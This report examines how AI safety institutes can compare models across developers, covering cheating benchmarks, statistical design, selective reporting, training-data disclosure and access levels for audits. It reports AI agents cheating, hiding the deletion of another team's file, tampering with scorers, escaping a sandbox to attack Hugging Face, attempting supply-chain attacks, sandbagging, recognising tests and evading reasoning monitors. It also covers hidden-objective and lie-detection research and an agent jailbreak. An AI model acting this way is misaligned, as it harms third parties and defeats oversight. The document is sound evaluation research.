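The cheating benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. Agents can also cheat by tampering with the software that scores their work.

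Gray Swan calculates how often a model cheated in each scenario and averages the 25 rates. The averages ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 percent:

| Developer | Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
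| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Several developers | Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests a real difference between developers. But Google's models span 55 points, almost as much as the whole table. Testing only Gemini 3.8 Flash would put Google last, even though its best Gemini 4 model ranks ahead of Claude Opus 5. Many of the finer rankings are also uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its exact place among the best models is unclear, although its rate is far below Grok 4.7's.

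The ranking also depends on the type of failure. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A developer's cheating rate is a poor guide to its overall safety, so an institute needs a separate estimate for each risk.

Gray Swan does not say on the tracker's main page what kind of access it had. An ordinary customer with API access could run the cheating test, which only requires giving a released model a task and some tools and recording what it does. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It may therefore have closer contact with some of them than a customer would, and it has a financial interest in its relations with the companies it ranks.

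The results do not explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated so much more often than the Gemini 4 models. Google might have changed the tasks it used in training, the way it rewarded success or the size of the model. Any of these could have produced the difference, and more runs of the benchmark would not distinguish between them. Gray Swan's tracker is good evidence that an outsider can compare developers with little privileged access, but explaining the differences requires other information or experiments.

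### Why more developers help more than more queries

The four parts of a test result from the first section, with shorter names, show how much an institute can learn from a given set of tests:

*score = overall mean + developer effect + model effect + sampling error*

Sampling error is the part due to chance, including the luck of which tasks the institute picked.

Suppose the developer effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, the model effects 6 points and the sampling errors 3 points. The institute tests four models from each of five developers, 20 in total. To find the uncertainty in the overall mean, it squares each standard deviation and divides by the number of separate cases:

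*variance of the mean = 10²/5 + 6²/20 + 3²/20 = 20 + 1.8 + 0.45 = 22.25*

The standard error is the square root of this variance, about 4.7 points. Almost 90 percent of the variance comes from the developers, because there are only five of them. The institute could try to improve its estimate in several ways:

| Design | Variance from developers | Variance from models | Variance from sampling | Standard error |
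|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, four models each | 20 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 4.72 |
| The same models, ten times as many queries | 20 | 1.8 | 0.045 | 4.67 |
| Five developers, eight models each | 20 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 4.60 |
| Ten developers, four models each | 10 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 3.34 |

Running ten times as many queries barely changes the standard error, even if the extra queries use new tasks, which reduces sampling error as much as possible. Doubling the number of developers reduces the standard error to about 3.3 points, but an access agreement can only add developers that already exist.

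These standard errors apply when the institute wants to generalise beyond the developers it has tested, for example to companies that may soon enter the market. If the five developers make up the whole industry and the institute wants to know only their average performance, the developer term drops out and the standard error is 1.5 points. If it wants to know only about those 20 models, the model term drops out too and the standard error is about 0.7 points, which ten times as many queries would reduce to 0.2. Even with very accurate measurements of today's models, the institute could know little about how the next company's models will behave.

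The precision of a comparison between two particular developers depends mostly on the number of models tested from each. With one model from each, the standard error of the difference is about 9.5 points, and unlimited queries would reduce it only to 8.5. With four models from each, it falls to 4.7.

Repeating the same tasks reduces sampling error less than adding new ones. The UK AI Security Institute calculates its error bars by dividing the standard deviation of a model's per-task success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. Suppose a test has 36 tasks, and a model has a 20 percent chance of success on half of them and an 80 percent chance on the rest. With ten runs of each task, the standard error is about 5.4 points. With 100 runs it is still about 5.0, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The problem is smaller when an institute compares two models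 on the same tasks, since an unusually hard set will probably lower both scores.

AISI's error bars show the uncertainty in one model's average, not how much developers differ. But AISI has also published HiBayES, a statistical framework for nested test results, such as runs within tasks and tasks within subjects. The same kind of method can estimate developer and model effects together.

### Why few developers make causes hard to test

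An institute cannot measure precisely how much developers differ when there are only a handful of them. In the example, the true standard deviation of the developer effects is 10 points. Even if the scores of five developers reflected this spread exactly, the 95 percent confidence interval for the standard deviation would run from about 5 to 30 points. With ten developers, it would run from about 6 to 19.

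Finding out why the models differ is harder still. Suppose three of the five developers penalise cheating during training, and their models have the three lowest cheating rates. Even if the practice had no effect, the chance of this result would be one in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three developers out of five. If five of ten developers used the practice, the chance of their models having the five lowest rates by luck would be only one in 252.

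A yes-or-no practice can also split five developers into two groups in only 15 ways. If an institute examines 16 practices on which the developers differ, at least two must produce the same split, and those two will fit the scores equally well however many queries the institute runs. Companies copy one another and hire one another's staff, so many practices probably go together and the problem arises with far fewer than 16.

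Only very large effects would be detectable. With the standard deviations above and four models from each developer, the difference between the three companies that penalise cheating and the other two would have to be about 31 points to be statistically significant on a standard test. With ten developers in two equal groups, about 15 points would be enough. Testing more models helps little if each developer treats all its models alike. Comparing two models from a developer that changed a practice between them is more useful, but the developer has usually changed many other things too.

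Experiments can make up for the small number of developers. To study political persuasion, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took open models of different sizes and gave them all the same conversational training, so that differences in this training would not distort the measured effect of size. Larger models were more persuasive, but additional training aimed at persuasion made a bigger difference than size. AISI could not hold training constant for closed models, and where developers had not disclosed a model's scale, it used outside estimates of the computing power used in training. The experiment provides good evidence about the open models, but the leading closed models might respond differently to the same changes.

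### Unequal effort

Models given the same tasks may also not have the same chance to succeed. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, which raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also reached a 25 percent success rate while processing only about 13 percent as much text.

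A gain of 10 points is as large as the standard deviation between developers in the example. If staff spend two weeks adapting their tools to one company's models and no time adapting them to another's, they could create an apparent developer effect of that size. The effect would appear in every model from the favoured company, so averaging over more models would not remove it.

Using one standard scaffold for all models makes the effort equal, but the scaffold may suit one developer's models better than another's. An institute could instead spend the same number of staff hours adapting its tools to each model. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it is expensive and depends on the skill of the staff. For a ranking, it may be best to run both versions and report whether the order changes.

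Limits on computing power create a similar problem. AISI found that letting agents use more computing power during a test changes their measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve and how fast frontier models appear to improve. Suppose one developer's models solve most of their tasks quickly, while another's keep improving for hours. A low limit will favour the first developer and a high limit the second. An institute can avoid favouring either developer by publishing scores at several limits.

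Results that an institute collected for other reasons may be even less comparable. CAISI searched its past test records for cheating, and NIST warns that the benchmarks in that analysis may cover different models or numbers of samples. AISI sometimes tested a later checkpoint of an older model but plotted the score at the model's original release date, which could make early models look too capable and so understate the pace of progress. An institute cannot always fix these mismatches by repeating the test, because it may have lost access to the older model.

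### Failures that nobody thought to test

A shared test cannot measure failures that its designers did not think to count, even if an institute runs it on 30 models. Drug trials partly solve this problem because staff record unexpected adverse events, which analysts can count later. Analysts can use transcripts of AI tests in a similar way, but only for behaviour that the test could elicit.

AISI has found important behaviour this way. It once set up a hacking task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. AISI says this set off a security alert but did no damage. In a later, more serious case, AISI discovered during routine hacking tests that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI then studied why Anthropic's Mythos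 5 had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which targets a victim through software it relies on.

When an AI institute notices a new failure, it can build a test for it and run the test on every company's models. AISI, which now has an evaluation for unauthorised supply-chain attacks, reports that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such activity more often than the company's earlier models did. An institute can collect new evidence this way on every model still available, whereas a drug regulator that discovers a new side effect usually has to search old records in which nobody looked for it properly.

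Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute found a few cases of this while looking for sandbagging. If one developer's models recognise tests more often than another's, the same test will make their models look better than they are by different amounts. Running more queries would make the comparison more precise but would not remove this bias.

Other failures occur before a developer has a finished model to offer for testing. In July 2026, as Faisal describes, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final model could not have caught this incident, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models,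 wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's employees. It has an interest in the proposal, since it has taken steps to become such an evaluator.

Apollo's argument is strongest for risks that depend on how a company supervises its models, for example whether its monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to warnings. Two companies could supervise their models very differently even if the models had identical scores. To compare their supervision, an institute would need information about the companies' procedures as well as test results.

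## Training data and internal evaluations that institutes do not see

Institutes rarely see developers' internal evaluations or training information. An institute can have one without the other, and missing evaluations limit pooling in a different way from missing training information.

### What internal evaluations would add

An institute can repeat many of a developer's internal evaluations. The developer's results matter most when the institute cannot repeat the test, because the developer never offered that model version, the test is expensive, or only the developer's staff thought to look for the failure.

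Internal evaluations also show how thoroughly each company tested its models. Suppose two developers report that they have never seen their models sabotage a task. If the first checked ten runs and the second checked 10,000, the first model's true sabotage rate could still be as high as 26 percent, while the second's is probably below 0.03 percent. An analyst who records both results only as "none found" gives them equal weight, even though the second is much stronger evidence.

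Full reports can also correct misleading results. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may report a dangerous ability only as measured with safeguards on. The model then looks less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak. Full reports and transcripts could also help evaluators tell whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

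### How companies published their antidepressant trials

Drug research offers a rare chance to measure selective reporting, because the FDA holds results that companies never published. The psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the two sets of results for 12 antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). The FDA's files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients:

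| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94 percent were positive, when the FDA's figure was 51 percent. The drugs' average benefit over placebo was also 32 percent larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, and the exaggeration ranged from 11 to 69 percent for individual drugs. The study could not determine how much of the discrepancy was due to companies and how much was due to journals rejecting negative results.

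Companies can also hide a trial with a negative result by pooling it with others. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* re-examined the 74 trials and found that 32 had no article of their own. Nine of these were unpublished, and the other 23 appeared in articles that combined several trials. Only 5 percent of such articles reached a negative conclusion. Most did not examine whether the drug worked better than a placebo, the question the trials were designed to answer.

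Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 paper by examining 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative ones, seven appeared as negative, six were unpublished, and two appeared only in a combined article with a positive result. The team counted 11 percent of the older negative trials as openly reported, compared with 47 percent of the newer ones. The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell by half and disappeared when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

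The FDA knew about the missing trials because it receives each trial's plan in advance. Having the plan also stops a company from quietly changing what the trial was meant to measure. Outsiders have no comparable list of AI developers' tests, so anyone who pools developers' public reports, like a doctor reading journals, cannot tell which results are missing.

Developers could register their planned release tests with an institute before running them. A register would have to leave out the many informal tests that staff run during training, and someone would have to enforce it. US law has required companies to register many drug trials since 2007, but Turner and colleagues found that the government had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

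### Picking the best of 27 model variants

Selective reporting has already affected Chatbot Arena, a widely used public leaderboard of AI models. People compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard uses these votes to score each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several unreleased variants privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. It counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and ten from Google, all tested between January and March 2025.

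The highest of several scores is partly luck, as is AISI's best-so-far line. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 under one name and 1,052 under the other, and four other models ranked between the two entries. If every score had the margin of error seen in this test, the best of 27 identical entries would typically be about 20 points too high.

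Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes the size of the effect. It notes that the two scores' confidence intervals overlap, as they should for identical models. It also objects that the researchers arbitrarily chose the spread of scores in a simulation where private testing raised scores much further. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as people vote on the released model.

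New votes remove only the part of the gain that comes from luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. If the first really was better at pleasing voters, more votes would have confirmed its lead. Choosing it would have been sensible, but the public score would then describe the developer's best candidate on this particular test, and a company that entered only one model would have had no candidates to choose from.

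The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants, and they found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and lets any developer submit as many variants as Arena's system can handle. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

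An institute that records all its own results avoids this bias in its own tests, but it still needs to know how many variants the developer tried before submitting one, and which tests guided the choice. If the developer chose the variant that refused most often on a well-known safety test, the institute should expect inflated scores on similar tests.

### Training data that resembles the test

A model can also score well because its developer trained it on the test questions or similar ones. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on data with different shares of Chatbot Arena prompts. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but improved its performance on other tasks only a little. Arena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so the result does not show how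 far a model would rise on the leaderboard.

Developers do not have equal access to data from Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30 percent. If the companies with the most data trained on it, their models could have gained an advantage that looks like a difference in general ability. Training records would show whether those companies had trained on the data.

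Institutes can avoid much of this problem by keeping their own tasks private, as Gray Swan does. Privacy protects a test less once a model has taken it, because the prompts usually pass through the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data. They suggest adding "canaries", distinctive pieces of text that let an evaluator check later whether a model has learned from the test. An institute that keeps writing new questions can therefore guard against leaked ones without seeing the training data.

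### Failures that several developers share

Training information would be harder to replace with test results when models from different companies fail in the same way. If five companies' models all give the same dangerous advice, the companies may have made similar mistakes separately, trained their models on the same source, or trained them on one another's outputs. The test results could look the same in each case.

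Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Models agreed substantially more often if they shared a developer or base architecture, and more accurate models also agreed more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors, and that question difficulty explained little of this trend.

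Estimates of the overlap depend on the task and the method. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause, along with similar training on human feedback and similar architectures. But some of this correlation would appear between any competent forecasters, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who thought it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

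*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found lower correlations, of about 0.38 to 0.65, between five models' results on 500 practical calculation problems. These correlations also partly reflect problems that are hard for every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which compares how often two models give the same wrong answer to a question with how often the other models in the study agree on a wrong answer to it. A mistake that every model tends to make therefore does not count as a link specific to those two.

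Even moderate overlap in failures matters to anyone who uses one company's model to check another's. Suppose two models each fail on 10 percent of tasks. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 percent. With correlations in the range that *The ORCA Benchmark* found, both would fail on about 4 to 7 percent.

An institute can measure this overlap from its own transcripts, but it needs training information to find the source. Shared sources also reduce how much it learns from testing more companies. In the previous section's example, the standard error of the average for five developers was 4.7 points. If three of them had bought the same training data and so had identical developer effects, the institute would have only three independent sources, and the standard error would be 6.8 points.

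Finding such links would take detailed disclosure. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of training-data disclosure, and only the fullest covers synthetic data (text that models generate for training) and how the developer produced it. Even that record could be incomplete, because developers also collect text from the web, some of it written by other companies' models.

### Looking for a hidden objective

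Training information may also help an investigator find the cause of a failure within one model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment led by researchers at Anthropic. They trained a model on documents describing flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also began to show other behaviours that reward models favour according to the documents, although nobody had rewarded it for them.

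Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it:

| Team | Access to weights | Access to training data | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Team 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Team 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Team 4 | No, API only | No | No |

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and using tools to look for meaningful patterns in a model's internal computations.

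The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data. Separating their effects would take teams with the weights but not the data, and teams with the data but only API access. Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

The training data was probably more revealing here than usual because it contained documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit. A developer that creates a bad objective by accident may have no such documents.

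An investigation like this could be useful for pooling even if only one developer allows it. Suppose an institute finds that one company's models cheat because a set of training tasks rewarded cheating. It can then ask the other developers whether they used those tasks, and compare the answers with their models' cheating rates. The developers could answer without handing over their full datasets. With so few companies, a correlation would still be weak evidence, but the institute would be testing a specific explanation instead of searching through dozens.

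### What developers share and why they withhold the rest

Brundage and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data or even basic documentation of how a developer had trained its model. Access to internal evaluation results was also very limited. The most open arrangements included some private documents, a staff interview and statements from the company on particular points. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. METR read unredacted material and could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

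Developers have several reasons to withhold information. Competitors could copy the way a company selects and filters its data. Privacy law restricts who may see some datasets, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. A record showing that staff knew about a failure before release could help someone who later sues the company. Internal evaluations raise security concerns because a transcript may describe a dangerous pathogen or a way past the model's safeguards.

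Commercial secrecy justifies restricting who sees training information, but not withholding it from everyone. Drug sponsors also have manufacturing methods to protect, and the FDA still receives them. The security argument is stronger, since a leaked transcript could harm people outside the company. Brundage and colleagues accept that some secrecy is legitimate but think it explains far less than all of the current gaps in public reporting. Companies also fear bad publicity, and outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons led a company to leave something out.

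An analyst who compares developers must learn about several competitors, and could accidentally reveal one company's methods to another. A review of a single company does not carry this risk.

### Partial remedies

An institute could begin by sending every developer the same short questionnaire. For example, it could ask:

- How many test runs looked for this failure, and in how many did it occur?
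- Were the safeguards on or off?
- How many versions of the model did staff test before choosing one for release?
- Did other companies' models generate any of the training data?

If the institute asked every company the same questions, it could compare their answers without the companies exposing whole datasets. This would work best for facts that a company can count, though even a precise answer could be false. The institute could not compare answers to a question such as "Did you test thoroughly for deception?"

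A signed assurance makes a false answer riskier for the person who gives it. In a simple case mentioned by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An evaluator can learn of a serious conflict from such a statement, but it provides no numbers to pool across companies.

Assurances are more reliable when later evidence can contradict them. Arena (2026) now requires developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to release. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it has tested the public version. Promises about training data are harder to check. Brundage and colleagues propose rewarding whistleblowers and suggest that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

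An institute can check some answers itself by reading files on site. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. Similarly, an institute's staff could read internal evaluations at each developer's offices and take away only agreed facts, such as the number of runs and failures. They could also rerun a random sample of the tests to see whether the developer had described them accurately. This would be a practical way to detect selective reporting, although staff could not sample tests that the developer had left out of its files.

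Some safeguards for on-site work would make pooling harder. Brundage and colleagues describe dividing sensitive material among different auditors so that no one sees all of it. If each auditor sees only one company's material, nobody can notice that two developers bought the same data. Dividing the work by subject would be better for pooling, with one small team reading about training data at every company and another reading internal evaluations.

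Secure computation could eventually allow comparisons without anyone reading the data. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run an agreed calculation on private inputs and release only the result. In principle, an institute could use one to check whether its test questions appear in a training set, or to measure how much two developers' datasets overlap. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system for private model evaluations, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

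Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove a specific claim about its data, such as that a dataset contains none of the institute's questions, without revealing anything else. The developer first commits to a digital fingerprint of the data, so that it cannot change the data later without detection. These proofs still need too much computing power for routine use on the largest models. A proof about one dataset also does not establish that the developer used no other data, so the institute would need separate evidence that the dataset was complete.

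## API access compared with access to a model's internals

An institute can use an ordinary API to give every developer's model the same test and record what it does. Deeper access mainly helps the institute judge each model more accurately. It helps less with comparing companies, because the numbers one model computes internally have no agreed meaning in another company's model.

### What each kind of access permits

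Visible reasoning can help an evaluator tell whether a model could not do a task or whether it refused or held back. The final answer may look the same in each case. However, visible reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and is less likely to include incriminating details. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. Comparing companies by counts of suspicious reasoning could therefore be misleading, because a developer whose models write less down will look better.

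Testing a version of a model without safeguards lets an evaluator measure the model's capabilities separately from its tendency to refuse. Suppose one model can solve 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks but refuses half of them at random, while another can solve 30 percent and never refuses. Both will score about 30 percent unless the evaluator tests a version of the first model that does not refuse.

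Developers themselves make the model versions with refusals removed, and some may remove refusals more completely than others. If two models can each solve 60 percent of the tasks, but one still refuses a fifth of those it could solve, that model will score only 48 percent. An institute can detect this by counting refusals in its transcripts.

Output probabilities show how likely a model was to give answers it did not give. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular one-word answer, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. With output probabilities, the evaluator can read that probability after a single query. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can also use output probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, which gives developers a reason to withhold them.

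Fine-tuning lets an evaluator test, for example, how dangerous a model could become if someone stole the weights and removed its refusals. Access to the model's activations lets an evaluator build a probe, a small separate model that searches them for signs of lying, for instance. An evaluator with the weights can also change the model's internal computations and see how its behaviour changes. Developers can offer some of these tools through a special API without handing over the weights, so API testing does not have to be black-box.

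### What CAISI and AISI have received

Both institutes have had versions of models without safeguards, and CAISI uses them to evaluate capabilities relevant to national security, according to NIST. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes a range of models, from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could also see the scores Anthropic's filters gave each exchange, which helped them refine their attacks.

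OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists similar access for UK AISI's work on biological misuse. AISI received unreleased prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards and models with certain guardrails removed, and OpenAI switched off some protections during testing. AISI could also read the reasoning of the separate models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. AISI confirmed that both companies had given it non-public tools.

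AISI used this access to produce more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. But CAISI made one of its most serious published findings by attacking a product already on sale. It found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for a user. CAISI's testers combined these flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and broke through its protections about half the time. Seeing the product before its release had helped them understand its design. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of their report.

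None of these accounts mentions either institute examining the activations or weights of a closed model. Outsiders have also had little chance to fine-tune one. OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss before release to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company asked outside experts to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. For such tests, permission to fine-tune would not much help an institute that lacked computing power.

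Even black-box access has had gaps. AISI could not verify that OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). In September 2026, AISI reportedly received no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic released that model only to approved partners, so an institute left out of early testing could not buy access as a customer.

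### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument for deeper access. It mainly argues that queries alone can leave dangerous abilities and weaknesses hidden. Che and colleagues (2025) added evidence from open-weight models, using tests that modify a model instead of only varying its inputs. Charnock and colleagues summarise that work as showing that evaluators with access to a model's internal state can attack it more effectively and get more robust results than with queries alone.

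Recent proposals for AI auditing build on these arguments. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to internals in proportion to an audit's scope and the confidence it needs to provide. Casper also co-wrote that proposal and Charnock and colleagues' paper, so the three papers are not entirely independent endorsements.

Other researchers have treated black-box access as a necessary minimum or argued that the right level of access depends on the question. Evidence that access to internals can help an auditor does not establish how much it helps, or whether the auditor could do as well with more queries.

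### Trading access for queries and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured these trade-offs by varying three resources together: how much of a model the auditor can see, how many queries the auditor can make, and the size of the auditor's probe, which stands in for computing power. For each combination, they trained probes to carry out an audit and tested them on new cases.

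Each level curve in the plotted results joins combinations of resources that give the same audit quality. If a curve joins high access and few queries to low access and many queries, an auditor can substitute one resource for the other. If more access with the same number of queries doesn't improve audit quality, the auditor gains nothing by bargaining for it.

A researcher needs full access and known correct answers to draw these curves, so an institute could not draw them for a closed model during an audit. The curves also depend on which probes the researchers tried, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

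The researchers trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on artificial data about two groups. The auditor had to estimate the fairness gap, which is the difference between the average outputs for the two groups. If a classifier outputs yes for 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other, its fairness gap is 0.15.

Queries and computing power mattered most. Going from 4 to 100 queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The benefit of more queries would be expected from simple statistics, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If an auditor subtracted one group's average from the other's, the standard error could be as high as 0.5 with 4 queries but no more than 0.1 with 100.

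For the second task, the researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They chose the substitute input so that the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no answers, the probes scored about 0.5 however many queries they had. Averaged over the other resources, adding the model's raw output score raised AUROC by 0.08. They also tested hidden layers, which are internal stages of the model's computation. The layer closest to the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input 0.05. Beyond about 100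 queries per model, more data made little difference.

How much access to internals helps here depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers substituted the nearest input that produced the opposite answer. Those answers had such low confidence that the raw output scores were enough to detect the substitution almost perfectly. A developer that could forge convincing activations would be harder to catch than the one in the experiment, which passed on the real activations from the wrong input.

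### Catching lies by four language models

The third task used Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, language models from four developers. Each model judged whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such an instruction and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

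The table gives average AUROC across the four models with the largest probes. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.698 | 0.806 | 0.863 |
| Output probabilities | 0.727 | 0.847 | 0.904 |
| Hidden layer closest to the output | 0.924 | 0.965 | 0.981 |
| Five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

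Most of the benefit of access came from the hidden layer closest to the output. An auditor with that layer and 100 transcripts did better on average than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Two combinations of layers and transcripts scored 0.981, so at that score, access to five more layers made up for having about 2,400 fewer transcripts. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035 at any level of access.

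The rate of exchange between queries and access varied from model to model:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 |

Additional transcripts fully compensated for the missing layer with Mistral and Gemma, but fell far short with Qwen. A rule giving institutes the same access to every company's model would therefore not make their lie detectors equally accurate across those models.

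The deeper layers also seemed to matter more for Mistral than for the other models. That may be largely because the researchers compressed each layer's activations to 256 numbers. A simpler probe given the uncompressed activations scored 0.994 on Mistral using only the layer closest to the output, and adding the deeper layers raised the score only to 0.997.

The advantage of access to hidden layers may also be smaller outside the experiment. Each model's input included its instructions, so its activations could contain traces of the instruction to lie as well as signs of lying. Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. On these lies, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

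The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on one kind of lie, in which a model picks a false answer to a multiple-choice question from a user with harmful intentions. Extra training data made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse on average at detecting new kinds of lie, probably because it fitted them more closely to the original kind. An institute whose probes are excellent at detecting known kinds of lie could still miss the lies it most wants to find.

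### Why activations do not pool across developers

An institute with access to every developer's activations might need a separate lie detector for each model. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language model. They used one probe for many small classifiers in the manipulation task, but those classifiers all had the same arrangement of layers.

Models from different companies often differ in how many layers they have and in how many numbers, called activations, each layer produces for each piece of text. Mistral 24B has 40 layers with 5,120 activations each, while Llama 70B has 80 layers with 8,192. Qwen 72B has the same dimensions as Llama 70B, but their activations are not interchangeable because what each number represents depends on the model's own training. The 500th number in Llama may be unrelated to the 500th in Qwen.

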